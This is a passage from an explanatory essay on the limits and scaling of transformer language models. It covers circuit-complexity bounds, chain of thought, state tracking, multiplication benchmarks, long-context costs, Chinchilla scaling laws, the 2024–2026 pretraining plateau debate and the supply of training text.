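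### The limit without intermediate steps

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, made this limit precise by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates without loops, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1. TC0 is the class of yes-or-no problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve, with one circuit for each input length n. The depth of these circuits stays fixed as n grows, and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Merrill and Sabharwal also require that a single program with very little memory can generate the circuit for any n.

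Merrill and Sabharwal proved that TC0 circuits can reproduce everything a transformer does in one pass, if the number of bits of precision it uses grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. A transformer that answers without intermediate steps can therefore solve only problems in TC0. The precision condition is realistic because actual models use a fixed number of bits, such as 16 or 32. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any design as parallel as the transformer will have a similar limit, so the parallelism that made very large training runs practical may also restrict what the resulting models can compute.

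*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) explains why tracking the five cups is probably beyond this limit. The task is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth may grow in proportion to log n. If TC0 and NC1 differ, as theorists widely conjecture, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five cups through swap sequences of every length. Circuits of fixed depth can track four cups. Following chess moves that list only the starting and destination squares, or computer code that keeps swapping variables, is difficult for the same reason as tracking five cups.

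These results are about exact answers to arbitrarily long inputs, and a deep model can go a long way before the limit matters. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, considered every task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, which includes the five cups. For any such task, they proved that some transformer with d layers can handle inputs of up to

2^((d − 9)/4) + 1 tokens.

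This gives about 55 tokens for 32 layers and about 220,000 for 80 layers. These are the lengths the construction guarantees, so a better construction might handle longer inputs.

Making a model wider helps far less than making it deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects and recorded how far into a sequence each model stayed at least 95 percent accurate. By the formulas they fitted, a model with six layers and 512 numbers per token stays that accurate for about 23 rearrangements. Doubling the width to 1,024 raises this to about 30, while increasing the depth to 24 layers raises it to about 310.

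### Written steps as extra computation

A model that writes down the order of the cups after each swap no longer needs more layers for more swaps. The network has no running state of its own, but the text records the current order, so the same few layers can produce each new line from just the previous line and the next swap.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the gain depends on the number of steps. The second row of this table includes a tighter bound from their 2025 paper.

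| Number of intermediate steps | For an input of 1,000 tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | About 1,000 | Every task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, and some others |
| Up to any fixed power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as some fixed power of n |

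A short chain of thought adds little in theory, and the large gain comes once the chain is about as long as the input. That gain is still limited, because a simple computer with memory proportional to n could solve anything a transformer can solve in n steps. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

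The positive results assume a slightly idealized transformer. Its attention splits its weight equally among the tokens it selects and ignores all others, which real attention only approximates. It can also normalize one part of a vector separately from the rest.

These theorems remove the simplest theoretical objection to the sufficiency claim. A fixed number of layers limits what a model can compute before its next token, but not what it can eventually work out by writing more tokens. Writing out the steps is slow, because they have to come one after another. Repeating a block of layers more times for longer inputs would take fewer steps. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a number of repeats proportional to log n is enough for the five cups, while the same number of written steps is not.

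Layers with a fixed-size memory resemble recurrent networks, which keep a running state. Merrill and colleagues proved that several early designs of these layers, including Mamba, are also limited to TC0, because a computer can calculate all their updates in parallel. In experiments, a simple recurrent network learned to track rearrangements with a single layer, while no fixed number of layers was enough for Mamba or a transformer. The proof covers memories whose update rule ignores the input or changes each entry separately. Kimi Delta Attention, which replaces ordinary attention in most layers of Kimi K3, falls outside the proof because each update depends on the token's key and affects several entries together. It may therefore be able to track more than ordinary attention can, but the theorem doesn't show that a trained model does so.

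### What training finds

A proof that some set of weights solves a task doesn't show that training will find those weights. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied what language models learn by training them to report the order of objects after a series of rearrangements. They then changed the first rearrangement in the input, restored some of the original internal vectors at different layers, and checked whether the original answer came back. This showed where in the network the model combined the information.

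The models consistently learned to combine rearrangements in a tree, much like the pairs of swaps above, and none appeared to simulate the sequence one step at a time. Some first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used the tree for the rest. This second method was less reliable and sometimes failed on long sequences. Chance largely determined which method a model learned, although Li and colleagues could steer the outcome by first training the model on a suitable task. Two models that perform equally well on short sequences may therefore perform very differently on long ones.

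Written steps add computing power only if the model uses them. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) describes a test with swaps among four boxes. The researchers replaced the arrangement at one written step with a different one and let the model continue from there. Larger models followed the written steps more closely, whatever post-training they had received. This reliance also means that one wrong step can make the later steps wrong.

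Format also affects accuracy. In early trials with five unlabeled boxes, all the small models got nearly every step wrong. The researchers then labeled the positions and had the models restate each swap, so the test would measure tracking rather than the ability to follow a format.

### Multiplication, then and now

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, made multiplication a well-known test of whether models can combine simple steps into a long calculation. ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55 percent of the time, and GPT-4 59 percent. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, it was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones.

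Training GPT-3 on worked solutions didn't fix this. Neither did training it far beyond the point where its scores stopped improving, which cost $50,000 for one version and $40,000 for another. Models often got the first and last digits of a product right and the middle ones wrong. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and a model can often guess the first digit from their first digits, so it can get both right without doing the whole calculation.

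Dziri and colleagues concluded that models match pieces of calculations they have seen before instead of learning the procedure. They also argued that errors accumulate in long calculations. If each of 100 steps is right 99 percent of the time, and one mistake ruins the result, the final answer is right only 37 percent of the time. LeCun makes a similar argument about long outputs in general. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the model never checks its work.

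The circuit theorems don't explain these failures. Multiplying two numbers is in TC0, as is multiplying n numbers of n bits each, so the theorems don't rule out a transformer that multiplies in one pass. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) found that the difficulty lies in training, at least for four-digit numbers.

A transformer with only two layers got less than 1 percent of products right when it was trained on multiplication problems and answers alone, and a 12-layer version did no better. A second method started training with worked solutions, in which 12 × 34 appears as 48 + 360 = 408. Each stage of training removed a few more tokens of the working until only the problem and the answer remained. With this method, the same two-layer network got every product right.

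Bai and colleagues worked out part of how it did this. The first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier tokens, and the second layer collected the ones it needed. For the third digit from the right, for example, it needed three such products and a carry from the digits to the right. The network trained on answers alone learned the outer digits but got stuck on the middle ones, which depend on the most products. It had the same capacity as the other network, but ordinary training led it to a poor solution and couldn't get it out.

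*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to writing numbers in a line. If the products of digits are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step depends only on its neighbors, and a network with 321 weights can multiply. However, somebody who understands multiplication has to choose the grid. Sutton's bitter lesson is a warning about this kind of help, which would be hard to provide for tasks whose structure nobody knows.

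How well current models multiply depends on whether they have to answer immediately. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, told GPT-5.2 to reply with only the number. It correctly answered every product of two numbers up to 126, but gave 10,314 for 127 × 82, when the correct answer is 10,414. It also couldn't tell whether the string 11000 contains an even number of ones. Written reasoning didn't always help, since in the ordinary web interface GPT-5.2 often thought at length about a short string of brackets and still misjudged whether they balanced.

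Larger tests from April 2026 found that accuracy falls as numbers get longer. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) gave models 10,000 problems as text, images and, where possible, speech. Accuracy was often close to zero for problems harder than multiplying two five-digit numbers without zeros. The models read or heard the numbers correctly more than 99 percent of the time, so the errors came from the calculation. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the strongest models multiplied numbers of up to eight digits correctly more than half the time, but every model failed at 15 digits.

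Models trained to reason before answering have raised this limit. The computer scientist Yuntian Deng told AIhub that OpenAI's o1 struggled mainly with numbers of more than nine digits, while GPT-4o, which answered directly, had trouble with four-digit numbers. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check by sanand0 (2025), tested models on seven multiplication problems, five times each. By a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, including the product of two nine-digit numbers. No model solved that one in May 2025, but the answer key then contained a rounding error, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

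A model that can use a calculator or write a program has no such limit on the size of the numbers. But Sato points out that it may attempt a small multiplication without the tool to save time, and get it wrong. In practical work, then, avoiding the failures of 2023 now depends on the model choosing a tool when it needs one. Those failures are still good evidence that ordinary training on answers doesn't reliably produce a general procedure, even when the network has the capacity for one.

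### A small memory instead of a long window

Written steps can also preserve information after the original text has left the context window. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws* (Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues, 2026) studies this using artificial languages simple enough to analyze exactly.

A program generates each text in one of these languages from a tree. It picks +1 or −1 at random for the root, then adds three branches below each value. For each branch, it copies the value above 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks a new one at random. After eight levels, the 6,561 values at the bottom form the text. The higher levels don't appear in the text, but they shape it, as a book's subject shapes its chapters and a chapter's subject shapes its paragraphs.

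A model with a short window can continue the most recent values plausibly. But it loses the evidence about the higher levels, so it begins each new part with less information about the whole text. Each part looks right on its own, but the parts are inconsistent with one another. Gaitonde and colleagues compare the result to a long, ambiguous answer to a yes-or-no question.

The effect shows up in the sum of all the values. In a genuine text the sum is often far above or far below zero, because so many values go back to the same root. When the parts drift independently, they tend to cancel out. If the tree has h levels, d branches at each point and a copying probability of ρ, the variance of the sum, divided by the length of the text, grows like

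(dρ²)^h in the true language, but (dρ²)^w for a model whose window covers only w levels.

Here dρ² is 3 × 0.81 = 2.43. A window that covers five of the eight levels misses three, so leaving constants aside, it makes the variance too small by a factor of 2.43³, or about 14. The window has to grow in proportion to the text to get the variance right.

In a second language, each point in a tree has one of three colors, which must differ from the color of the point above it. The text shows only the colors at the bottom, and it is invalid if no valid tree fits them. Transformers with small windows almost never produced a valid text, even though the parts of their texts were valid separately.

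A very small working memory solves both problems. The model only needs to store the values on the path from the root to its current position and a few recent neighbors. Tripling the text's length adds one level to the first tree, so the memory grows in proportion to the logarithm of the length rather than the length itself. Gaitonde and colleagues proved that this much memory is enough to produce the true language exactly. They also trained transformers to write down this memory at regular intervals. With a context of 64 tokens, these transformers came close to the correct statistics for texts of 6,561 values.

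But the researchers put the right notes into the training data, so the models didn't have to learn what was worth remembering. Real documents are also less regular than these trees. Summaries should work well when the model can predict what later parts will depend on, as a novelist can from the plot. They work badly when an unexpected question depends on a detail that seemed unimportant, such as a lawyer's question about a clause on page 40 that the summary left out. This is the main reason to keep the original text in the window, despite the extra compute.

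### The cost of a longer window

Ordinary attention compares every pair of tokens, so 8,000 tokens make 64 million pairs and a million tokens make a trillion. The text is 125 times as long, but there are 125² = 15,625 times as many pairs. Masking later tokens roughly halves both totals, so the ratio barely changes. The work of the feed-forward networks grows only 125 times, so attention takes up a growing share of the computation as the text gets longer.

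Memory is a separate problem. While it writes, a model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The space they take is

2 × layers × numbers per key × bytes per number × tokens,

where the 2 covers keys and values. Consider a model with 80 layers that stores 1,024 numbers for each key and each value, at two bytes per number. Each token then needs about 328,000 bytes. An input of 8,000 tokens takes up 2.6 gigabytes and a million tokens take up 328 gigabytes, for a single conversation. Even this assumes a common saving, in which groups of attention heads share their keys and values. If the model had 64 heads with 128 numbers each and they shared nothing, it would need eight times as much.

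A longer context also requires the model to handle positions beyond those it was trained on. The 2017 transformer added position vectors to its token embeddings. Many current models instead use rotary encoding, which treats the entries of each query and key as pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If one pair turns by θ per token, the score between positions m and n depends on the distance between them through (m − n)θ. Pairs that turn quickly help distinguish neighboring tokens, and pairs that turn very slowly help distinguish distant parts of the text. Training on 4,000-token contexts doesn't cover the angles that the slow pairs reach at 64,000 tokens.

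The simplest remedy is to divide every position by 16, so that 64,000 positions fit into the familiar range, and to train the model a little more on long texts. Researchers at Meta used this method in 2023 to extend models from 2,048 tokens to 32,768 with at most 1,000 extra training steps. But neighboring tokens then seem to be in almost the same place. Later methods therefore slow down mainly the pairs that already turn slowly and leave the fast ones nearly unchanged.

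Sparse attention reduces the number of comparisons between tokens. If each token attends only to the 4,000 tokens before it, a million tokens need about 4 billion comparisons instead of 500 billion. Information from further back can still arrive, because each layer passes it on by up to another 4,000 tokens, but it mixes with other information on the way. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced a more selective method in 2025. A small network scores all the earlier tokens, and the full attention operation runs only on the 2,048 with the highest scores. The amount of scoring still grows with the square of the length, though each pair takes much less computation, and attention in that layer can't use the tokens that weren't selected.

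Hybrids such as Solar Open 2 also save memory, because most of their layers use the same amount of it after a million tokens as after a thousand. The computation in their remaining layers, which use ordinary attention, still grows with the square of the text's length, so hybrids postpone the problem without removing it. A fixed-size memory must also discard information as the text gets longer, before the question is available to show what matters, though the ordinary attention layers can still access the earlier tokens.

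### Advertised and usable length

A model can accept a million tokens without making good use of them. Softmax is part of the reason. Suppose one token contains the answer, and its attention score is 10 points higher than the score of every other token. It gets 73 percent of the weight among 8,000 tokens but only 2 percent among a million, because so many irrelevant tokens each take a tiny share. To find the same fact in a longer text, the model has to distinguish relevant from irrelevant tokens more sharply.

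Developers used to demonstrate long context windows by hiding one odd sentence in a long text and asking the model about it. This task is easy because the question usually repeats words from the sentence. In 2024 researchers at Nvidia published a harder test, RULER, which also requires models to find several items, follow a chain of variables and count frequent words. Developers claimed that all 17 models tested could handle at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half performed satisfactorily at that length.

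NoLiMa, a test from 2025, removed the words shared by the question and the sentence that answers it. The text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To recognize the relevant sentence, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. Of 13 models with advertised context windows of at least 128,000 tokens, 11 scored less than half as high on texts of 32,000 tokens as on short ones. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, fell from 99.3 percent to 69.7 percent.

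Newer models are much better at finding information in long contexts. In one demanding test, eight nearly identical requests are hidden in a very long conversation, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the third. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent on this test at a million tokens, while its earlier model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5 percent. Such a large improvement within months counts against the view that transformers trained on internet text cannot handle long contexts.

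The question in such a test still specifies what the model should look for. Someone reviewing a large contract has to notice that a definition on page 3 changes the meaning of a penalty on page 90, although nothing points to either page. That requires comparing many passages with one another, so a model that retrieves any single passage perfectly may still miss the connection.

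## What more pretraining still buys

A longer context window lets a model read more text, but how well it uses that text depends on its weights, which come in large part from pretraining. Developers can pretrain a larger model, use more text or choose better text. Researchers can predict fairly well how much a larger model and more text will lower the loss, but much less well how much the lower loss will help people who use the model.

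### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law dates from 2022, when Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They summarized the results in one formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The second term is the penalty for having too small a model, and the third is the penalty for training on too little text.

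To test the formula's advice, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is

1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

The same calculation gives these results for other models:

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Size penalty | Text penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
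| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| A hundred times both | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, was too large and was trained on too little text for the amount of computation used. Chinchilla was trained with about the same computation, but it had a quarter of the weights and more text, and it beat Gopher on most tests.

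Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so ten times the weights and ten times the text require a hundred times the computation. That increase lowers the loss by 0.12, or about 6 percent. Another hundredfold increase lowers it by only 0.06. Shrinking gains are therefore part of the law, so a disappointing new model does not by itself show that the law has failed.

In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, recovered the data points from a figure in the DeepMind paper and found that the paper's fitted values match them poorly. Their refit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. It puts Chinchilla's loss at 1.97 and the gain from a hundredfold increase in computation at 0.09, down from 0.12. It also agrees better with Chinchilla's design of 20 tokens per weight. At the best ratio, a 1 percent increase in weights should lower the loss as much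 as a 1 percent increase in tokens. This is nearly true of Chinchilla under the refit, but under the original values the extra tokens would lower the loss about 60 percent more than the extra weights.

### What sets the floor and the slope

The term E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. Much of it is randomness in the text, such as which name follows "My sister's name is". But E is extrapolated from finite models, so nobody knows exactly how close current models are to it. The refit alone changed E by 0.13, slightly more than the reduction in loss that the original formula gives for a hundred times the computation.

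For years the exponents were also just numbers that fitted the data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive the exponent for text from two properties of the text itself. The first is how quickly the relation between two tokens weakens as the distance n between them grows, roughly as n^−β. A model can learn such a relation only if it stands out from the random noise in the training text, and this noise shrinks with the number of tokens P as P^−1/2. Setting the two equal gives the greatest distance at which the model can learn anything useful:

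n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

The second property is how much earlier text helps. As a reader takes more of it into account, the uncertainty about the next token falls toward a floor, H∞, and the remaining gap shrinks roughly as n^−γ. Replacing n with n* gives the scaling law:

L(P) − H∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For example, if β were 0.75 and γ were 0.3, the exponent would be 0.2. Ten times as much text would let the model use tokens 4.6 times further back and would remove 37 percent of the avoidable loss.

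Cagnetta and colleagues measured both properties in a collection of simple stories and in Wikipedia articles. They closely predicted the slopes of the loss curves for small transformers of two designs, without fitting anything to the curves. The derivation applies when the amount of text is what limits the network and the network quickly learns to use everything within its reach. It hasn't been shown to hold at the scale of leading models. If it does, the returns to more text depend mostly on the language, and a slightly better transformer won't change them much.

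### The plateau dispute

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Sutskever thought the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Other outlets reported that several companies' new models were improving less than expected. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered that "there is no wall". A month later Sutskever told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computing power was growing while "we have but one internet".

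Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were drafting laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs lead to more capable AI, just as developers were turning to other methods. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. It cost far more to use than GPT-4o, and many users found it only modestly better.

The two sides often meant different things by a plateau. It could mean that the loss had stopped falling as computation grew, which would break the scaling law. It could also mean that developers had stopped making their training runs much larger, or that the loss was still falling but users hardly noticed. In 2024 there was little public evidence to distinguish these possibilities, because leading companies no longer published their losses or the size of their training runs, and few released models had used much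 more pretraining computation than GPT-4.

Raschka says he thought throughout 2025 that pretraining was "not plateauing" but "boring". Reinforcement learning was producing faster gains, so it got the attention.

### OpenAI's loss data

In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 base models on a fixed set of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the most recent models below 0.8.

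Raschka explains that the chart uses natural logarithms, as the Chinchilla formula does. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 is therefore a perplexity of e^0.91, or about 2.5. With base 2, it would be about 1.9. GPT-4's figure is less than half of Chinchilla's, but the two aren't directly comparable because they come from different text split into different tokens. Code is easier to predict than prose because it is full of brackets and repeated names.

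The chart partly supports both sides of the plateau dispute. The flat stretch that Mowshowitz noted, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, lasted almost three years, and OpenAI's pretraining had stalled for most of that time. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was larger than the others and had a lower loss, about the same as GPT-5.5's a year later. Making the model bigger still lowered the loss in early 2025, but OpenAI chose not to build its next models that way. From GPT-5.3 on, the loss fell quickly.

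Cotra and Denain, of the research organization METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. The probability that a model typically gives to the true next token grows by about 2 percent a year at the first rate and about 17 percent a year at the second.

The ratio of seven is uncertain. The earlier trend line takes more than three and a half years to fall by 0.08, but GPT-4's loss was already that far below GPT-3.5's. The line therefore averages over an early drop and a long flat stretch. The later line covers less than a year. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has since given a range of four to ten, depending on how the lines are fitted.

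The test text is a more serious limitation. OpenAI acknowledges that the set is small, and no outsider can inspect it. Recent models have trained on more code than older ones, which would lower their loss on code even if they were no better at anything else. They may also have seen newer programming libraries. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

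Ivanov tested the worry about code on 19 open models, using text that appeared after all of them had been trained. The models' losses on code, web pages and other text were strongly correlated, and the relationship between loss and ability was much the same whichever kind of text was used. This eases the worry about code in general, but it doesn't validate OpenAI's particular sample.

OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, a model that predicted the whole file as well as before would score 0.96 instead of 0.91, because the same total loss would be spread over fewer tokens. The flat stretch could therefore hide some progress. This would not explain the later fall unless the tokenizer changed again.

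### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud appeared around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's graph. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years before that, so it had a backlog of ideas and a lot of computing power for larger runs. It could have trained GPT-6.2 in the five or six months after Spud, since outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three or four months.

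Larger runs alone could produce a similar curve. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training computation instead of dates, which would help settle whether they did. If old and new models fell on one smooth curve, scale would be enough to explain the lower losses. If the new models had a lower loss than the old curve predicts, OpenAI must also have found better methods or better text.

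A third possibility is that AI is speeding up the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses a METR investigation of Anthropic, which found that the company's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. The investigators thought AI automation was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. However, they measured overall ability, which includes the effects of later training, and the public version of the report leaves out their reasons.

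Anthropic published its own loss curve in December. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years. This fits the catching-up explanation well. If AI assistance were the main cause, the change should be at least as sharp at Anthropic, where the public evidence for such assistance is strongest. But the companies measured their losses on different text, so the comparison is weak evidence.

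The explanations also lead to different forecasts. If gw is right, the fall should slow in 2027 as the backlog runs out. If AI assistance is the main cause, the fall should stay fast as the assistants improve.

### How much text is left

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of public text written by people was about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition. The plausible range was 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, developers would run out of it between 2026 and 2032.

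The amount of training computation that 300 trillion tokens can support depends on the size of the model. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight, they would be enough for a model with 15 trillion weights. Training it would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, or 46,000 times as many as Chinchilla took. But developers now prefer smaller models trained for longer, because they are cheaper to run. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimate that the leading models use up to 100 times Chinchilla's ratio. At 100 times the ratio, a model with only 150 billion weights would use up the same text after a hundredth of the computation. The shortage of text is therefore partly due to developers' preference for models that are cheap to run, and they could postpone it by training larger ones.

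They can also use the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) fitted a scaling law in which each repetition is worth less than the one before:

D′ = U + 15.4 U (1 − e^(−R/15.4))

U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect. With one trillion unique tokens, four passes are equivalent to about 3.7 trillion fresh tokens, so almost nothing is lost by repeating the text. Forty passes are equivalent to about 15 trillion, and the limit is 16.4 trillion, however many passes are made.

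That ceiling applies to ordinary training, in which a model eventually starts to memorize its text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2026), by Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues, asks how far a developer could get with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. Their main changes were these:

- They used about 30 times the usual weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling weights toward zero and so discourages memorization. The loss then kept falling as models grew, instead of rising again.
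- They trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Each model makes some errors of its own, and these partly cancel out.

An extrapolation suggests that, with unlimited computation, the combination would need 5.2 times less text than the standard method to reach the same loss. A single model one-eighth the size of the group could learn to imitate it and keep 83 percent of the benefit from averaging, so users wouldn't have to pay to run every model in the group.

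The experiments used 200 million tokens, and Kimi K2 was trained on tens of thousands of times more. Kim and colleagues' fitted curves suggest that the saving in data persists with more text. If it held up to 300 trillion tokens, that much text would train a model as well as about 1,500 trillion tokens would without it.

Changes to the network can help as well. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, trained models on 100 million tokens, repeated ten times. Some of the models ran the same block of layers repeatedly, which adds computation without adding weights that could memorize the text. They matched the best loss of a carefully tuned standard transformer with 2.2 times less computation. Both studies suggest that the supply of text is a less strict limit than it appeared in 2024, although neither was run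 near the scale at which developers would need these methods.

### Text written by models

A model can also write training text, most simply by rewriting existing text. When Moonshot tried this while developing Kimi K2, a model trained on ten different rewrites, once each, correctly answered 28.9 percent of the questions in a factual quiz, compared with 23.8 percent for a model trained for ten passes over the original text. The rewrites contained no new facts, but the varied wording apparently made the existing ones easier to learn.

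Rewriting can lose rare facts, and the risk grows with each generation of models. If a fact appears in one of every thousand passages, a model that has learned this frequency perfectly still has a 37 percent chance of never mentioning it in a thousand passages of its own. The next model, if trained only on those passages, would then never see the fact. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output lose rare material first and eventually produce nonsense, which they called model collapse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that adding generated text to the human text, rather than replacing it, prevents the collapse. Developers normally keep the human text, so the risk of collapse calls for care but doesn't rule out rewriting.

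As with reinforcement learning, generated text can go beyond what people have written if a program can check it. An unchecked, generated essay about history can't go far beyond its sources and may introduce mistakes.

None of this shows how far synthetic text can replace human text in the largest models. Patel and Han call this a crucial question but did not test it. They see no particular reason why synthetic text would fail, but if it does, they expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall.

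### Better text or better models

Patel and Han wanted to know how much of the progress in pretraining between 2019 and 2025 came from better text and how much from better models. For each year they took a method of building and training a model and a collection of text, both openly published. The models ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The earliest collection was about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The latest was Ultra-FineWeb, a much larger collection filtered with a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

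They then trained combinations of the two, such as the 2019 model on the 2025 text. Losses can't be compared fairly between models trained on different text, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. With 10¹⁹ operations of training, the better text reduced the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of 12.0, and the better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were largely independent, so together they would reduce it by a factor of roughly 44.

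The main caveat is that the experiment was small; training Chinchilla took nearly 60,000 times as much computation. At Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to weights, 10¹⁹ operations would be enough to train a model of about 300 million weights on 6 billion tokens, fewer than even the 2019 collection contains. The experiment therefore measures the value of choosing text well, but gives little evidence about the value of having more of it.

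Patel and Han also think the result may not carry over to large models. A small model has little capacity, and junk uses up capacity it needs for better text. A large model can absorb almost everything, and a developer who filters too strictly has to repeat the remaining text many times, which can be worse than including mediocre pages.

The experiment probably undervalues better models, too. Patel and Han argue that work on architecture has helped mainly by making very large runs possible, keeping them stable and within the available memory. A small experiment cannot show this benefit. Some improvements also grow with scale. Chen and colleagues added layers to a model partway through training, on the theory that networks learn simple patterns first and need depth later. This reduced the computation needed by a factor of 1.55 at 10²⁰ operations and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10²¹, and their formula projects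 a factor of 2.7 at 10²⁵. The same change would have looked minor in a test at 10¹⁹ operations.

The finding is still a problem for the strong scaling hypothesis, which leaves little room for human judgment about the text. At least at small scale, that judgment improved results more than six years of published changes to the model did. Someone who takes Sutton's bitter lesson seriously could answer that the best filters are learned, and that an AI system could automate the experiments. Patel and Han mention such automation, which would speed up progress on data.

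### Whether it is still internet text

Ultra-FineWeb consists of web pages that people wrote for their own reasons, and a program only chose which ones to keep. The twelvefold saving therefore came entirely from internet text. This supports the pretraining claim, but not the idea that any large scrape of the web is good enough.

Commissioned text can supply what the internet hardly contains. For example, a company can pay mathematicians to write out the intermediate steps that published proofs usually omit. The model still learns in the same way, but someone had to notice the gap and pay to fill it. Synthetic text falls between internet text and commissioned text. A rewritten encyclopedia article still gets its content from the internet, while millions of machine-checked proofs depend on the internet mainly because the first model learned to write proofs from it.

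None of this affects the architecture claim, but the sufficiency claim depends on how much new text each new ability requires. Suppose a developer commissions 50,000 worked examples of insurance disputes. If the model also becomes better at tenancy disputes and employment law, it has learned something general from the original text and the new examples together. If it improves only at insurance, the developer will have to buy another 50,000 examples for every other kind of dispute, and "more kinds of data" will mean solving problems one at a time. Developers rarely publish what they commissioned or which skills improved, so outsiders usually can't tell which is happening.

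### From lower loss to useful ability

A fall of a few hundredths in the loss sounds trivial, but it can matter a great deal on long tasks. Suppose a model can solve a problem only by getting 100 crucial tokens right, and that its chances at each one are independent:

| Probability of each crucial token | Average loss on these tokens | Chance of getting all 100 right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.003% |
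| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 90% |

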